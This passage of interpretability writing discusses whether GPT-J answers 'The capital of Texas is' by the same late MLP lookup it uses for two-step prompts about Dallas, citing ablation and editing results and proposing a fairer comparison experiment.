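A model that can retrieve "Austin" late when it has to infer "Texas" doesn't necessarily do so when the prompt is "The capital of Texas is". The early layers can process "Texas" in that prompt, and attention may deliver "Austin" before a late lookup is needed. In GPT-J, removing the country's name from the last token's state had little effect on one-step answers, which suggests that most of them don't depend on a late lookup of this kind. Merullo and colleagues did see the country's name appear at GPT-J's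 last token before the capital did, but only for one-to-one relations.

Late MLPs can also affect answers to direct questions. When Zhang and colleagues used two-step prompts to edit only the deeper MLPs, GPT-J also gave the new answer to 66.6% of direct questions. Those direct questions must therefore produce a state at some position that activates the edited weights. Before the edit, those weights may have retrieved the old answer, strengthened it or contributed nothing.

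A fairer comparison would be to switch off the same deep MLPs at the last token only, for both "The capital of Texas is" and the Dallas prompt, and measure how far Austin's lead over other state capitals shrinks. If it shrinks only on the Dallas prompt, the late lookup is a fallback for subjects that the model has to infer. In a third prompt, "Dallas is in a state whose capital is", the relation comes after "Dallas", so the model could not already have used it to look up Austin at that token.
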